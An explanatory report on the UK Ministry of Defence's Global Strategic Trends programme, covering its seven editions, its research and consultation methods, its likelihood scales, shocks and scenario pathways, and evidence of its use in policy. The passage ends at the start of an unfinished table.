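# The UK Ministry of Defence's Global Strategic Trends programme: editions, method and use

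## What is Global Strategic Trends, and who is it for?

Global Strategic Trends (GST) is a series of reports in which the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) describes how the world might change over roughly the next thirty years. The ministry commissioned the work in 2001 and has produced seven editions, the first in 2003 and the latest in 2024. As well as armies and weapons, they cover population, climate, energy, trade, religion, technology and the prospects of whole regions. For most of the programme's life, a think tank inside the ministry wrote the reports: the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre (DCDC), at Shrivenham near Swindon.

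The stated aim of the reports is to give planners an impartial picture of what may lie ahead, because without one they tend to assume a future that suits the plans they already have. DCDC has never offered the reports as forecasts. In the sixth edition, *Global Strategic Trends* (2018), it wrote that GST "does not attempt to predict the future (it cannot)".

### Why a defence ministry looks thirty years ahead

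In the programme's third edition, *Strategic Trends* (2007), DCDC estimated that a weapon system can take more than 15 years to design and acquire, and may then stay in service for 20 to 30 years, or in some future cases up to 50. On those figures, a warship begun in 2007 would join the fleet after 2022 and leave it between 2042 and 2052. That edition looked out to 2036, around the middle of the ship's working life. DCDC made the same argument about alliances, peace-building after wars and the supply of trained people, all of which take years to build up.

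Long-term planning has to compete with annual budgets. In the House of Commons Public Administration Select Committee's *Oral evidence* (2014), Bernard Jenkin, the committee's chair, told officials that an 18-month delay to the carrier programme had saved £150 million in the year but added £650 million to the total cost. The officials replied that it was not for them to answer for the Treasury.

The terms "horizon scanning" and "foresight" recur throughout the series. Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of change that could matter later. Foresight is structured thinking about several possible futures, rather than predicting one. Officials use the two terms loosely. Jon Day, who then helped run the government's horizon scanning, told the committee that there was "so much theology" about the difference, and preferred to speak of strategic, long-term thinking.

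The first edition, the Ministry of Defence's *Strategic Trends* (2003), defined the other two terms and gave an everyday example. A trend is a discernible pattern of change, such as the rising average age of the UK population. A driver is a factor that influences or causes the change, in this case better healthcare that lets people live longer. The same example can illustrate the broader terms. A horizon scanner might notice an early trial of a drug that slows ageing. Someone doing foresight would compare a Britain in which most people work until 75 with one in which they retire at 60, and ask who would be available to join the army in each.

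"Driver" has since gained a second meaning. The Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024), a short official summary of the seventh edition, lists six global drivers of change, which are broad families of trends. Ageing falls under one of them, "demographic pressures". Population ageing is therefore an example of a trend in GST 1 but part of a driver in GST 7.

### Origin and editions

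In the 1998 Strategic Defence Review, its reassessment of the armed forces after the Cold War, the government said the ministry needed to understand its future strategic context. The ministry issued a paper called *Future Strategic Context* in February 2001 and commissioned the continuing programme that May. The first workshops began, by coincidence, on 12 September 2001, the day after the attacks on the United States. The Joint Doctrine and Concepts Centre (JDCC), as DCDC was then called, wrote the papers in the first half of 2002 and finished a pilot version in July, which it shared with other departments. It stopped updating the text on 24 January 2003 and published GST 1 in March. The ministry planned to draw on it for a defence white paper due that summer.

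Paul Norman of DCDC, in his 2016 slides *Global Strategic Trends Programme*, dated the second edition to about 2005 and noted that it had only limited internal circulation. The later editions have firmer dates. The Ministry of Defence's GOV.UK page *Global Strategic Trends (fourth edition)* (2010) dates GST 4 to 12 January 2010 and GST 5 to 30 June 2014, and the ministry's page for *Global Strategic Trends: Out to 2055* (2024) dates GST 7 to 27 September 2024.

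| Edition | Published | Looks out to | Distinguishing feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GST 1 | March 2003 | 2030 | Seven subject areas, from the physical world to the military |
| GST 2 | About 2005 | No public text | Limited internal circulation |
| GST 3 | January 2007 | 2036 | More than 500 outcomes, with a scale of probability |
| GST 4 | January 2010 | 2040 | Greater focus on defence and security |
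| GST 5 | June 2014 | 2045 | Thirteen themes, then their effects by region and country |
| GST 6 | 2018 | Mid-century | Four "future worlds" set beside the trends |
| GST 7 | September 2024 | 2055 | Five pathways to a different world order |

Two official accounts misdate early editions. A Cabinet Office blog post, *Horizon Scanning* (2014), dates the first Global Strategic Trends to 2010, perhaps because GST 1 and GST 3 were titled simply *Strategic Trends*, while the 2010 edition has "Global" in its title. The executive summary of GST 7 dates the third edition to 2010. That would be correct if the internal GST 2 were left out of the count, but the same summary calls the 2018 edition the sixth, which is correct only if GST 2 is included. The date on GST 3 itself, January 2007, shows that both accounts are wrong.

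The series has not kept to a regular timetable. The early editions came about two years apart, and GST 7 came six years after GST 6. According to a government foresight blog, *Are you ready for the trends that will shape tomorrow* (2018), DCDC updates the report every four years, which was true of the most recent interval at the time.

### Official status

The ministry publishes GST but does not adopt its findings as policy. GST 1 opens with a notice that its findings represent the view of the JDCC, not the policy of the government or the MOD. Later public editions carry similar disclaimers. In GST 3 the ministry called the report "a source document for the development of UK Defence Policy" and, on the same page, denied that its findings were an official position. The two statements are consistent if GST is read as material that policymakers are free to use or ignore.

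The disclaimer lets the writers reach uncomfortable conclusions without committing ministers to them. In its instructions for GST 3, the ministry attributed much of the programme's value to "its independence from MOD decision-making". DCDC had editorial freedom, but the same instructions set the thirty-year horizon and listed the outputs the ministry wanted. Norman's slides show DCDC inside the military chain of command, under Joint Forces Command, with a two-star officer in rotation as director. It had 70 staff at the time, 37 military and 33 civilian, including four Swedish officers and one Australian.

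GST is written at the lowest level of classification so that as many people as possible can read it. But the GST 1 team had access to most of the relevant UK intelligence and left out anything inconsistent with it. When the team could not reveal a secret source, it cited an open one. GST may therefore reflect classified judgements that outside readers cannot check.

### Intended readers and documented use

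GST is mainly for planners inside the MOD, who write long-term policy and strategy and decide what equipment the forces will need. The ministry has also addressed it to other government departments from the start, and the GOV.UK page for GST 7 also lists the UK's allies and partners. The general public has been asked to contribute too. GST 1 came with a questionnaire and invited people to tell the MOD what future challenges it should expect, and in GST 3 DCDC "cheerfully invited" readers to report errors.

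Allies are an intended audience. Norman listed among the programme's purposes that it should "be a tool of influence", supporting British engagement overseas and bringing allied concepts and policy closer to Britain's own. Minnich (2025), writing for a US defence studies centre in Hawaii, described GST 7 as a crucial framework and discussed it with two members of the British team. Peter Olive, a former Royal Navy officer, wrote in *Navigating a more dangerous and uncertain future* that several nations now take part in the programme and many more collaborate with it. These accounts show that some allies read GST and cooperate on it, but not whether any changed a plan as a result.

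In the UK, the best evidence of GST's influence concerns the 2015 National Security Strategy. Lunn and Scarnell, two researchers at the House of Commons Library, judged in December 2015 that GST had been "one of the main contributions to the policy-making process" behind the strategy. Their view carries some weight because they worked for Parliament and had no stake in DCDC's reputation. However, most readers encounter it as a quotation that DCDC chose for the introduction to GST 6, and it does not link any particular decision to a particular trend.

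Campbell McCafferty directed the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office team that prepares for emergencies. In 2014 McCafferty told the committee that the team used GST to inform the National Security Risk Assessment, and named antimicrobial resistance, climate change and demographics as trends that appeared in both. That assessment looked up to 20 years ahead and contributed to the national security strategy, so a thirty-year study was clearly relevant to it. DCDC has separately said that elements of GST 6 helped to develop the National Risk Assessment, but this claim comes from GST's producer rather than a user. GST is also less suited to that assessment, which McCafferty described in 2014 as covering only the next five years and guiding local emergency planning.

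Most other claims of use also come from the ministry. The GOV.UK page for GST 4 says it informed a defence green paper. When GST 5 appeared, the defence minister Andrew Murrison said in the Ministry of Defence's *MOD identifies future strategic trends* (2014) that past editions had informed the national security strategy. The introduction to GST 7 says its emerging findings contributed to the 2023 Integrated Review Refresh, an update of the government's foreign and defence policy. This is plausible because the research was well under way by then, but the ministry has not said which findings the drafters used.

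Parliament's 2010 inquiry into who makes national strategy is sometimes added to the list. The committee published its report, *Who does UK National Strategy* (2010), that October. In a written submission to the inquiry, *The Making of British Grand Strategy*, Lindley-French (2010) proposed a cross-government group to build on DCDC's trends work. The submission shows that one academic thought well of the programme, but it also implies that the government had not yet made full use of it.

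The evidence linking GST 7 to the 2025 Strategic Defence Review mostly shows how it was meant to be used. While the review was still in progress, the ministry's page for GST 7 said the edition "will be an important body of evidence" for it, and Olive called the edition's publication an early milestone in the process. The ministry later cited the finished review and GST 7 side by side in the foreword to the Ministry of Defence's *Future Operating Environments 2040* (2026). This shows that the ministry considers the two compatible, but not that the reviewers relied on GST 7.

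Officials have been cautious about how widely government uses the reports. At the 2014 hearing Jenkin asked Rear Admiral John Kingwell, then DCDC's director, to rate the government's use of them out of ten. Kingwell gave no score. He praised other departments for helping to produce GST 5 and suggested that it would be useful to them, but did not say that they had used it. Day conceded that there was not always a mechanism for getting long-term work to ministers. According to *Horizon Scanning*, the Cabinet Office had tried to widen the audience that summer with a session at which directors from across Whitehall heard from DCDC's experts and added their own insights, though their attendance does not show that the work influenced them.

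### From trends to military conclusions

Critics have found GST weaker at working out what global trends mean for the armed forces than at identifying those trends. In 2007 the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore published a commentary on GST 3: *Strategic Trends 2007-2036 Right Horizon Scanning, Wrong Military Responses*. Its author accepted the dangers DCDC had identified, including uneven growth, cultural friction and scarce resources, as ones that few analysts would dispute, but objected that DCDC's conclusions were "too rooted in the realm of military aspects of security". Poverty and water shortages may cause violence, but armed force will not necessarily relieve them.

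The commentary also argued that DCDC gave too much attention in GST 3 to the spread of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which are hard to acquire and use. Small arms, rocket-propelled grenades and mines spread far more easily, and RSIS thought them the greater concern over any period.

This criticism is partly unfair to GST 3, because the ministry had told DCDC to identify the "generic Defence and Security implications" of its analysis. A study written to that order will dwell on what soldiers might have to do, and shouldn't be read as a complete plan for dealing with poverty. The point about small arms still stands, because it concerns which military danger deserves priority. By 2014 the programme had moved some way towards its critic's position, though the criticism may not have been the reason. Kingwell told the committee that the focus of GST 5 was global and strategic,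 "and not defence and security", and that the military implications would follow in separate work.

That separate work has taken a different form after each recent edition. GST 4 led to *Future Character of Conflict*, which, according to the Ministry of Defence's introduction, was meant to describe what military forces were likely to experience in future conflicts and identify the areas essential to their success. GST 5 led to *Future Operating Environment 2035*, which covered about twenty years rather than thirty. The ministry removed that document from its collection page, *Global Strategic Trends Programme* (2013), in September 2025.

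After GST 6, DCDC planned a set of follow-up projects instead of a single sequel. It had identified 40 strategic implications, issues that it thought someone would need to address, and planned to follow up selected ones through "strategic implications projects". DCDC intended to publish some of the resulting papers, including a few written with international partners, and expected to classify others. GST 7 repeats this plan. Outsiders cannot judge the programme's full influence on defence because some of the work closest to military decisions is secret.

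Two follow-ons to GST 7 are public. The ministry announced *Nordic Synthesis: Implications from Global Strategic Trends 7* on the GOV.UK page of DCDC's successor, Defence Futures, without giving a date. *Future Operating Environments 2040*, published in March 2026, is the clearest case of one document depending on another. In it, the ministry tested the implications for defence across all five of GST 7's pathways and looked for what the resulting worlds had in common. The ministry called conditions that recurred in every world "good bets", which force designers should plan for directly, and those that appeared in many "probable bets". It advised planners either to prepare for unlikely conditions with severe consequences or to accept the risk knowingly. The use of GST 7 is traceable, though the same part of the ministry wrote both documents.

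### Who produces it now

The body that produces GST has changed its name three times. The JDCC wrote GST 1, and by January 2007 it had become DCDC, the name on every edition since. DCDC became Defence Futures after the ministry's Strategic Command launched a new Integration Design Authority on 1 July 2024, though GST 7 still carried the old name when it came out that September. A wider reorganisation of the ministry then turned Defence Futures into Defence Futures and Force Design, which now sits within the Military Strategic Headquarters. The last change puts the people who study the long term in the same organisation as those who design the future armed forces. That could bring the trends closer to decisions about equipment, but it could also reduce the distance from decision-making that the ministry prized in 2007.

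The ministry's GOV.UK pages for the programme list no eighth edition, and its staff were still building on GST 7 in March 2026. The next edition would be due in 2028 if the ministry follows the four-year cycle described in the 2018 blog.

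## How does the team turn evidence and consultation into trends and drivers?

DCDC's Futures Team, which researches and writes GST, gathers evidence topic by topic, sends its findings out for comment and then condenses them into a few broad drivers. The steps vary between editions. GST 6 is the best documented because its introduction explains how the team worked from early 2016 onwards.

### Choosing the topics

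The team began GST 6 by rereading earlier editions for gaps, inconsistencies, lasting trends and subjects that needed more study. It then searched online to find which future-focused topics had attracted the most publications since GST 5 came out in 2014. Norman's slides show this search as clusters of subjects, including "Transhumanism" and "Energy and Environment". An online survey collected more ideas, with replies from five continents. A workshop of academics, officials, companies and non-profit bodies tested the ideas and settled on 39 topics. The team added three more during the research, for a total of 42.

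A count of publications measures how much attention a topic already gets, so it tends to miss subjects that few people have written about, which are the ones horizon scanners most want to find. The survey and the workshop may have made up for this, but the ministry did not record which of the 39 topics came from which source.

### Reviewing earlier claims

Norman's slides also include a map of hundreds of short claims from GST 4, each with its page number. Many have a reference to a matching passage in GST 1 or GST 3, and the map sets them against the section headings of GST 5.

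Reviewers added queries, some of them asking for more precision. In response to the claim that terrorism is unlikely to work, a reviewer wrote "Work in what way?", and the claim that 14% of undiscovered oil probably lies in the Arctic drew "So what about the other 86%?" In another note, a reviewer asked what "globalisation" means. Reviewers also noted where DCDC had changed its position. In GST 4, DCDC expected Russia to oppose NATO expansion strongly, whereas in GST 1, according to a note, it had speculated that Russia might join NATO.

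GST 5 describes a similar exercise. Ministry of Defence staff compared the first four editions to make an "enduring trends map", commissioned essays on nearly 30 topics, and combined old and new material in a more detailed map of how the trends affected one another. This helped them spot assumptions that needed evidence.

Such a review can expose loose wording and changes of mind. But it compares editions only with each other, so it cannot show whether a claim repeated in three of them is a lasting trend or an assumption that each team inherited from the last. The slides also list the queries but not the answers.

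### From research papers to five themes

For GST 6, a member of the Futures Team researched each topic, starting with the literature and then holding workshops and interviews. For most topics the team also commissioned at least one outside paper, for a total of more than 70 pieces of academic research from 42 institutions. The Department for International Development, then Britain's aid ministry, provided the foundation research for two topics, and the New Zealand Defence Force contributed two papers.

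The researchers then identified trends and projected them forward, using statistics where they had suitable data. For example, GST 5 reported the full range of United Nations estimates for world population in 2045, from 8.3 billion with a low birth rate, through 9.3 billion with a medium one, to 10.4 billion with a high one. Few trends have figures this good. The ministry also warned in GST 6 that the future "rarely follows the smooth projections of statistical models".

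Once each topic had its own paper, the team tested the findings separately and then together, at workshops and seminars with academics, other departments and partners in more than 40 countries. Officers from Australia, Finland, Germany and Sweden worked in the team throughout. The Development Analysis and Research Team, which was separate from the authors but also part of DCDC, acted as a red team, testing the logic and looking for contradictions and poor evidence. The ministry's account of the method does not include what the red team found or what the authors changed in response.

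The team now had 27 thematic topics, plus oceans and space, and enough regional material for 13 geographic chapters. It merged the thematic topics into five chapters: environment and resources; human development; economy, industry and information; law and governance; and conflict and security. Merging them also made it practical to do a cross-impact analysis, a method for judging how strongly each trend influences the others.

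### What changed in GST 7

For GST 7, the UK Ministry of Defence treated the world as a system with three main subsystems: society, economy and environment. The team first studied nine regions and five "shared spaces": the Arctic, the Antarctic, the oceans, space and cyberspace. It then compared the regional trends within each subsystem and developed its global trends from the similarities and differences. Starting with the regions makes it harder to mistake a European or American trend for a global one.

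The ministry counted more than 60 research papers, 47 academic institutions and over 10,000 people "engaged". The team visited 40 countries, in person or virtually, and included officers and civilians from Australia, Brazil, Finland, Germany and Sweden alongside the British staff.

These totals are hard to compare with those for GST 6. The 70 papers behind the 2018 edition were commissioned academic research, but the ministry doesn't say who wrote the 60 behind GST 7. It also doesn't define "engaged", so someone who answered a survey may count the same as someone who reviewed a chapter. The ministry called the level of collaboration "unprecedented" in both editions.

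The team also ran an AI-based literature review as one of several techniques for tracing second- and third-order consequences, meaning the effects of a trend's effects. DCDC had approval to test large language models, AI systems that generate text, and the ministry says that staff always cross-checked the results. In its account of the method, the ministry does not name the models, list the documents they searched, say how often staff found errors, or identify any finding that drew on either tool. Readers therefore cannot tell whether AI influenced the conclusions.

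### Dimensions, ring roads and drivers

DCDC has repeatedly changed the headings under which it sorts its evidence. For GST 1, the Ministry of Defence divided the subject into seven "dimensions" and held workshops on them. GST 3 reduced these to five, with none for economics or law alone. It also added three "ring road" issues, which the ministry expected to affect all human activity, and four key themes to bring together findings from different dimensions.

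| Edition | Main divisions | What connects them |
|---|---|---|
| GST 1 | Seven dimensions: physical, social, science and technology, economic, legal, political, military | Cross-references |
| GST 3 | Five dimensions: resource, social, political, science and technology, military | Three ring road issues (climate change, globalisation, global inequality) and four key themes |
| GST 5 | Thirteen themes, from demography to defence spending | Economics, religion, technology and globalisation, discussed throughout |
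| GST 6 | Five themes | Six drivers |
| GST 7 | Three subsystems, nine regions, five shared spaces | "Ring roads", six drivers and five contradictions |

GST 4 used the common STEEP headings: social, technological, economic, environmental and political. DCDC dropped the term "ring road" in GST 5 and brought it back in GST 7, where it has a different meaning and covers areas that link the three subsystems, such as governance, relations between powers, and information and technology.

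Both of the latest editions have six drivers, but the lists differ. DCDC's drivers in GST 6 were increasing human empowerment, power transition and diffusion, the centrality of information, accelerating technological advancement, increasing environmental stress, and changing populations and habitats. The Ministry of Defence's short summary of GST 7 gives the current list:

- competition for global power
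- demographic pressures, including ageing and migration
- climate change and other strains on the environment
- advances in technology and connectivity
- the transformation of economies and the move to new sources of energy
- inequality and pressure on governance

In GST 7's list of drivers, the "transition" of power has become "competition", information no longer has its own driver, and a new driver covers economics and energy. Human empowerment is no longer listed, although DCDC still described it as rising. Some of these changes reflect events between 2018 and 2024, including a pandemic and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, while others come from sorting similar material differently.

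Alongside the drivers, DCDC set out five "core contradictions", each a pair of opposing developments happening at the same time. They are interconnectivity and fragmentation, cooperation and confrontation, innovation and stagnation, growing authoritarianism and demand for transparency, and the weakening abilities and strengthening roles of states.

Trade shows both interconnectivity and fragmentation. Digital trade has tied economies more closely together, while protectionism and the sanctions on Russia have pulled some of them apart. A planner who looked only at digital trade would expect an ever more integrated world economy. The contradictions help guard against such simple extrapolation, but they leave open which side of each pair will prove stronger.

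### One trend followed through GST 7

DCDC grouped 22 numbered trends under the six drivers. Trend 8, for example, is that societies and economies "will become increasingly automated and artificial intelligence-dependent". It falls under the driver on technological advances and connectivity, alongside trends on the contest for a technological edge and the growth of digital connections.

DCDC's interest in automation widened over several editions. According to a note on Norman's map, GST 1 and GST 3 focused on military uses of autonomous machines. By GST 5, "Automation and work" was one of the 13 themes, and DCDC thought robots would probably be as common in 2045 as computers were in 2014. In GST 6, DCDC listed automation in the workforce and AI separately among 16 "focus areas", subjects with the potential for profound change.

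The regional chapters of GST 7 give some of the reasoning behind trend 8. DCDC expects East Asian countries to turn increasingly to automation to compensate for ageing and shrinking populations, and thinks that North America's strong technology sector could drive further advances. It is more cautious about the world economy, where it expects automation to grow in importance but thinks traditional mass production is likely to dominate manufacturing in the near term.

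DCDC then compared the trend with the other 21. Its cross-impact diagram connects the trends with thick lines for high influence and thin lines for medium influence. DCDC left out weaker links because it found that almost all the trends affect one another to some degree.

GST 7 explains how automation connects to several other trends. An ageing population (trend 21) encourages automation. AI-driven automation creates new demands for resources (trend 14), and the wider transformation of economies by technology adds to inequality (trend 19). DCDC also warned that societies that fail to adapt could face disruption and grievances. A defence planner could use these links to trace how a shortage of workers in one country might lead to unrest in another, which would be hard to see from any one trend.

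The diagram is better suited to starting a discussion than to ranking the trends, because it is less exact than it looks. Twenty-two trends form 231 pairs, which require 462 judgements if each trend's effect on the other is assessed separately. The ministry does not say who made the judgements, what scale they used or how they distinguished medium from high influence. The key also grades only the strength of an influence. Automation might ease a labour shortage and worsen inequality, and both effects would look the same.

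### How much consultation can settle

The range of people consulted has grown since 2003. The ministry thanked more than a hundred contributors to GST 1. They included a writer of military fiction and contributors from Goldman Sachs, Friends of the Earth and the Catholic Bishops' Conference, but every university listed was British. Consultation on the scale of GST 7 gives DCDC a much better chance of hearing objections before it publishes.

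DCDC does not explain in its published methods how it handles disagreement between contributors, or whether it gives a specialist's opinion more weight than a survey response. Suppose that economists at one workshop expected automation to create as many jobs as it destroyed, while engineers at another expected mass unemployment. DCDC could print the view it found more convincing, print both, or soften the wording until both groups accepted it. The uncertainty chart in GST 6 shows how widely assessments of each focus area varied, but not who disagreed or why.

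GST 3 is a partial exception, prompted by concern over Western bias. Feedback on earlier editions had called for wider viewpoints, so DCDC commissioned an online survey through LEAD International, a non-profit network of leaders in business, government, the media, charities and universities. The survey sought mainly non-Western views, and 286 members in five regions replied. Most agreed with DCDC's judgements on each of its four key themes. On population and resources, agreement was higher among African respondents (86%) than among Europeans (63%), which would be surprising if DCDC had simply written down a European view.

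DCDC also published some of the dissent. One respondent objected that it was "representing developing areas as the source of threat". After the survey, DCDC put more emphasis on adaptation to climate change and the continuing importance of religion. Comments about the gap between rich and poor also strengthened its decision to make global inequality a ring road issue.

The survey is good evidence that outside opinion changed the text, but weaker evidence that the edition was free of bias, because the respondents were reacting to themes DCDC had already chosen. They also belonged to a well-connected professional network, whose members may share more assumptions with British officials than their neighbours do.

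Later teams relied more on travel and foreign staff. The GST 5 team visited Brazil, China, India, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, as well as Western countries. The foresight partners named in GST 7 include Brazil, Chile, India, Singapore and South Africa, but not China or Russia. The list is only a selection, but the omission matters because GST 7 is so concerned with competition between those two countries and the West.

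Critics also often call GST pessimistic. In the LEAD survey, 76% of respondents thought DCDC's assessment was neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic, though they were judging only GST 3. In GST 5, DCDC conceded that the edition might seem to have "a rather gloomy, Malthusian outlook", a reference to the theory that population outgrows its means of support until war, famine or disease reduces it. DCDC said a negative tone was inevitable when looking for threats and challenges, but that human ingenuity and good policy left considerable grounds for optimism.

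That reply explains the gloomy outlook, but the outlook is still gloomy. The GST 1 team discarded subjects that were unlikely to have significant implications for defence and security. This rule is sensible for a defence ministry, but it leaves out much of what might go well, so the process was not designed to show whether life in 2055 will be better or worse overall.

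## How does the programme deal with likelihood and sudden change?

DCDC attached probabilities to its judgements in the early editions but later stopped. To account for sudden change, it first listed possible shocks and later described whole alternative futures.

### The likelihood scales

GST 1 tied four words for likelihood to percentages, and GST 3, published four years later, set out a different scale.

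| Wording | GST 1 | GST 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Will | 100% | Above 95% |
| Probable, probably | Above 90%, below 100% | Above 60% |
| Likely | 66% to 90% | Above 60% |
| Possible, possibly, may | Below 66% ("possible" only) | Above 10% |
| Unlikely, improbable | Not on the scale | Below 10% |

Some likelihood terms changed meaning between GST 1 and GST 3, so a reader who moves between the two editions can easily misread them. "Probable" meant more than 90% in GST 1, but in GST 3 it meant the same as "likely" and started at 60%. "Will" changed from meaning certainty to meaning near certainty, in keeping with DCDC's remark in GST 3 that nothing in the future is guaranteed.

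Both scales are vague at the lower end. In GST 1, "possible" covers both an event with a 1% chance and one with a 60% chance. GST 1 also uses "unlikely" and "almost certain", which are not on its scale. GST 3 has a term for anything below 10%, but its scale gives only a lower limit for "may", so readers have to infer that the term stops at 60%. Even with that limit, "may" covers anything from a 10% chance to a 60% chance.

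DCDC used the GST 3 scale to present alternative outcomes together. It wrote that by 2010 most people "will" live in towns and cities, then gave a less probable alternative in which uneven globalisation leaves many people living between town and country. Rear Admiral Chris Parry, then DCDC's director general, compared this to setting the odds on several runners in a race instead of betting on one. Words such as "probably" and "unlikely" still appear in the GST 4 claims on Norman's map.

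### Why DCDC stopped giving probabilities

DCDC assigned no probabilities in GST 5 or GST 6. In GST 6, the Ministry of Defence explained that looking thirty years ahead involves extrapolation and imagination, so figures "would be simplistic, and probably misleading". It expected readers to draw their own conclusions.

The argument against numerical probabilities has some merit. Nobody has a record of comparable worlds from which to calculate that an outcome has a 70% chance, and readers can mistake a printed figure for a measurement. But DCDC kept making judgements of likelihood. GST 6 uses "likely", "probably" and "almost certainly" throughout, without a table to explain them. One planner may take "likely" to mean 55% and another 90%, and neither can find out what DCDC meant.

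Claims without probabilities are also hard to score. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. The average over many claims shows whether the forecaster's confidence was justified. The score can't be calculated for a statement that something "could" happen, because the statement gives no probability.

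### Shocks

A probability scale helps with uncertain trends but is little help with events that break them (shocks), which DCDC treated separately from the start. For GST 1, it drew on a paper by the defence technology company QinetiQ, completed in April 2002, about "credible" events with high impact and low probability. DCDC cited the Argentine invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982 as an example of a shock, and the fall of the Berlin Wall to show that a shock can be welcome.

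GST 1 lists 44 possible shocks, including a shutdown of the Gulf Stream, the collapse of the euro and a Christian revival in the West. A shock only had to be credible to be included. DCDC wanted the list to stop people "putting more faith in trends than we ought".

A list of 44 events is bound to include some that happen. If each had a 5% chance of happening by 2030, about two would happen on average. At least three already have. A new disease killed millions from 2020, Syria used chemical weapons, and an international treaty banning nuclear weapons took effect in 2021, although no nuclear-armed state has joined it. These matches are little evidence that DCDC can predict events, and the list was more useful as a set of situations for planners to rehearse.

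The ministry asked DCDC to assess the probability, frequency and magnitude of shocks for GST 3. DCDC wrote a chapter on "strategic shocks", which it described as either very unlikely or very infrequent. The difference matters to planners because an infrequent event, such as a huge volcanic eruption, is almost bound to happen one day, while an unlikely one, such as the failure of an entire continent, may never happen. But the entries on a pandemic and on the collapse of the world economy give neither a probability nor a frequency.

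The entry on economic collapse appeared in January 2007, months before the global financial crisis began. DCDC suggested that a jump in energy prices or a series of failed harvests might set off the collapse, but the crisis started with American mortgage lending. The entry would have been of some use to a government preparing for failing markets, but it would have misled one deciding which risks to monitor.

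### Trends that run too straight

DCDC still relied mainly on projecting trends, which it called its "principal method" in the UK Ministry of Defence's 2014 slides, *Strategic trends programme*. In GST 6 it accepted feedback that this can give too linear a view of the future, because trends draw attention to continuity rather than disruption. For example, if world trade has grown for twenty years, a projection can show that growth slowing but not a blockade.

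GST 1 had already stated that its work showed where the world would end up if it stayed on its current path. In GST 6, DCDC added alternatives to the end of every thematic chapter, together with lists of discontinuities and watchpoints.

A discontinuity is anything that changes the path of a trend, so the term is broader than "shock". The list for the environment includes an attack on undersea cables, which would take hours, and public acceptance of the costs of sustainability, which might take decades. Some discontinuities were listed as shocks in earlier editions. A breakthrough in fusion power was a shock in GST 1 and part of one in GST 3, and GST 6 lists it as a discontinuity, with "cold fusion" as the example.

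Watchpoints are signs that some aspect of a future world is likely to emerge. Those for the environment include the adoption of carbon capture, more seabed mining and conflicts over resources. DCDC gave no thresholds and used a single list for all four of the chapter's future worlds. More seabed mining could therefore be a sign of either rival blocs grabbing minerals or a well-regulated global market.

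### Charting impact and uncertainty

GST 6 also has a chart that plots its 16 focus areas by their likely impact and how uncertain it is that the impact will occur. DCDC drew on several inputs, including a crowd-sourced survey. A larger marker means that assessments varied more. This is useful because an average can hide disagreement. If half the respondents think an outcome is nearly certain and half think it is nearly impossible, the average is the same as if everyone had given it an even chance.

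According to the foreword, the analysis "helps to quantify" confidence in the main drivers. This is hard to reconcile with DCDC's refusal, a few pages later, to give probabilities. The chart ranks subjects against each other, but readers cannot convert a subject's position into a percentage.

In *GST 7*, DCDC plotted its 22 trends instead, with impact on global security along one axis and uncertainty along the other. It called the uncertainty "perceived" and "subjective", and based the placings on its own analysis and its network of foresight specialists. These words accurately present the chart as a summary of opinion. DCDC advised readers to pay most attention to the outliers, and also to trends that strongly affect others. DCDC's description doesn't mention the spread of views, which was the most informative part of the GST 6 chart.

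### The four future worlds

The alternatives in GST 6 differ in whether states hold most of the power or it has spread to companies, cities and other groups, and in whether those who hold it mainly cooperate or mainly compete. Combining these two distinctions gives four worlds. DCDC adapted this approach from work by its partners, especially the Australian Department of Defence. Space, the oceans and the polar regions fare differently in each of the four worlds.

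| World | Who holds power | How they behave | What happens to shared areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateralism | States | Cooperate through global institutions | States protect them as a common interest |
| Multipolarity | Major powers leading blocs | Compete | Blocs put weapons in space |
| Network of actors | States, companies and megacities | Cooperate | Public and private bodies preserve and use them efficiently |
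| Fragmentation | States, companies, cities and criminal groups | Compete | Space becomes so congested that it may be unusable |

Planners can use the worlds to test an idea. A navy that depends on satellites might manage well under multilateralism but lose the use of them under fragmentation, which would be a reason to keep training crews to navigate without them.

The model's two axes can vary only two factors, so neither the speed of climate change nor that of technological progress has its own axis, though either might matter as much as the distribution of power. The model's descriptions also lean heavily towards cooperation, although DCDC later called it "value neutral". Its definition of multilateralism includes good governance, while its fragmented world has famine, pollution and violence.

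### A pathway from start to finish

The four worlds are end points, and the model does not include routes to them. DCDC also recognised that the real world will always be a mixture of the four. In *GST 7* it therefore added five pathways, each with a short scenario, a list of watchpoints and a discussion of implications. It did not say how likely any pathway is.

In Pathway 4, crises in Europe, the Indo-Pacific and elsewhere increase competition for resources and influence. Countries protect their own industries and hoard raw materials, trade splits into regions, and new weapons spread. Rivalry over the Global South then escalates into a devastating regional war with worldwide effects. After the war, governments cannot agree on a common approach, and the world retreats from globalisation.

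DCDC listed nine watchpoints for this pathway, and some have at least partly occurred since September 2024. One is escalating trade wars with substantial decoupling of supply chains. In April 2025 the United States and China raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100%, though they agreed to cut them the next month. Another is the failure of arms control talks. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

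Other watchpoints had already been partly met when the edition came out. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking ships in the Red Sea since late 2023, which affected freedom of navigation. Finland and Sweden had given up military non-alignment to join NATO.

The same event can fit several pathways. New NATO members are also a watchpoint for pathway 2, in which the current international system endures. The American withdrawal from the World Health Organization, which took effect in January 2026, fits pathway 3, in which the United States retreats from international institutions and China gains influence. DCDC did not say how many watchpoints should trigger a warning or which matter most. One of the nine watchpoints for pathway 4, "the current international order collapses", is closer to the outcome planners want to be warned about than to an early sign of it.

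DCDC presented most of the implications as questions, such as whether nuclear weapons will still deter war when power is more widely spread and new weapons are available, and whether islands of stability could form in a fragmented world. It also warned against letting the contest between the United States and China overshadow regional dangers. A planner would need further work, such as *Future Operating Environments 2040*, to turn these points into decisions about ships or soldiers.

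DCDC also uses "shock" more loosely in the pathways. It named growing rivalry between the United States and China as a potential shock facing Europe, but competition between powers is the first of the edition's 22 trends, so this rivalry is hard to call improbable.

### Checking past judgements

GST 1 is old enough to test. The claims below come from its summary of key implications, refer to the period up to 2015, and can each be compared with official figures or well-documented events. The percentages come from the edition's own scale.

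| Claim in GST 1 | Stated likelihood | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
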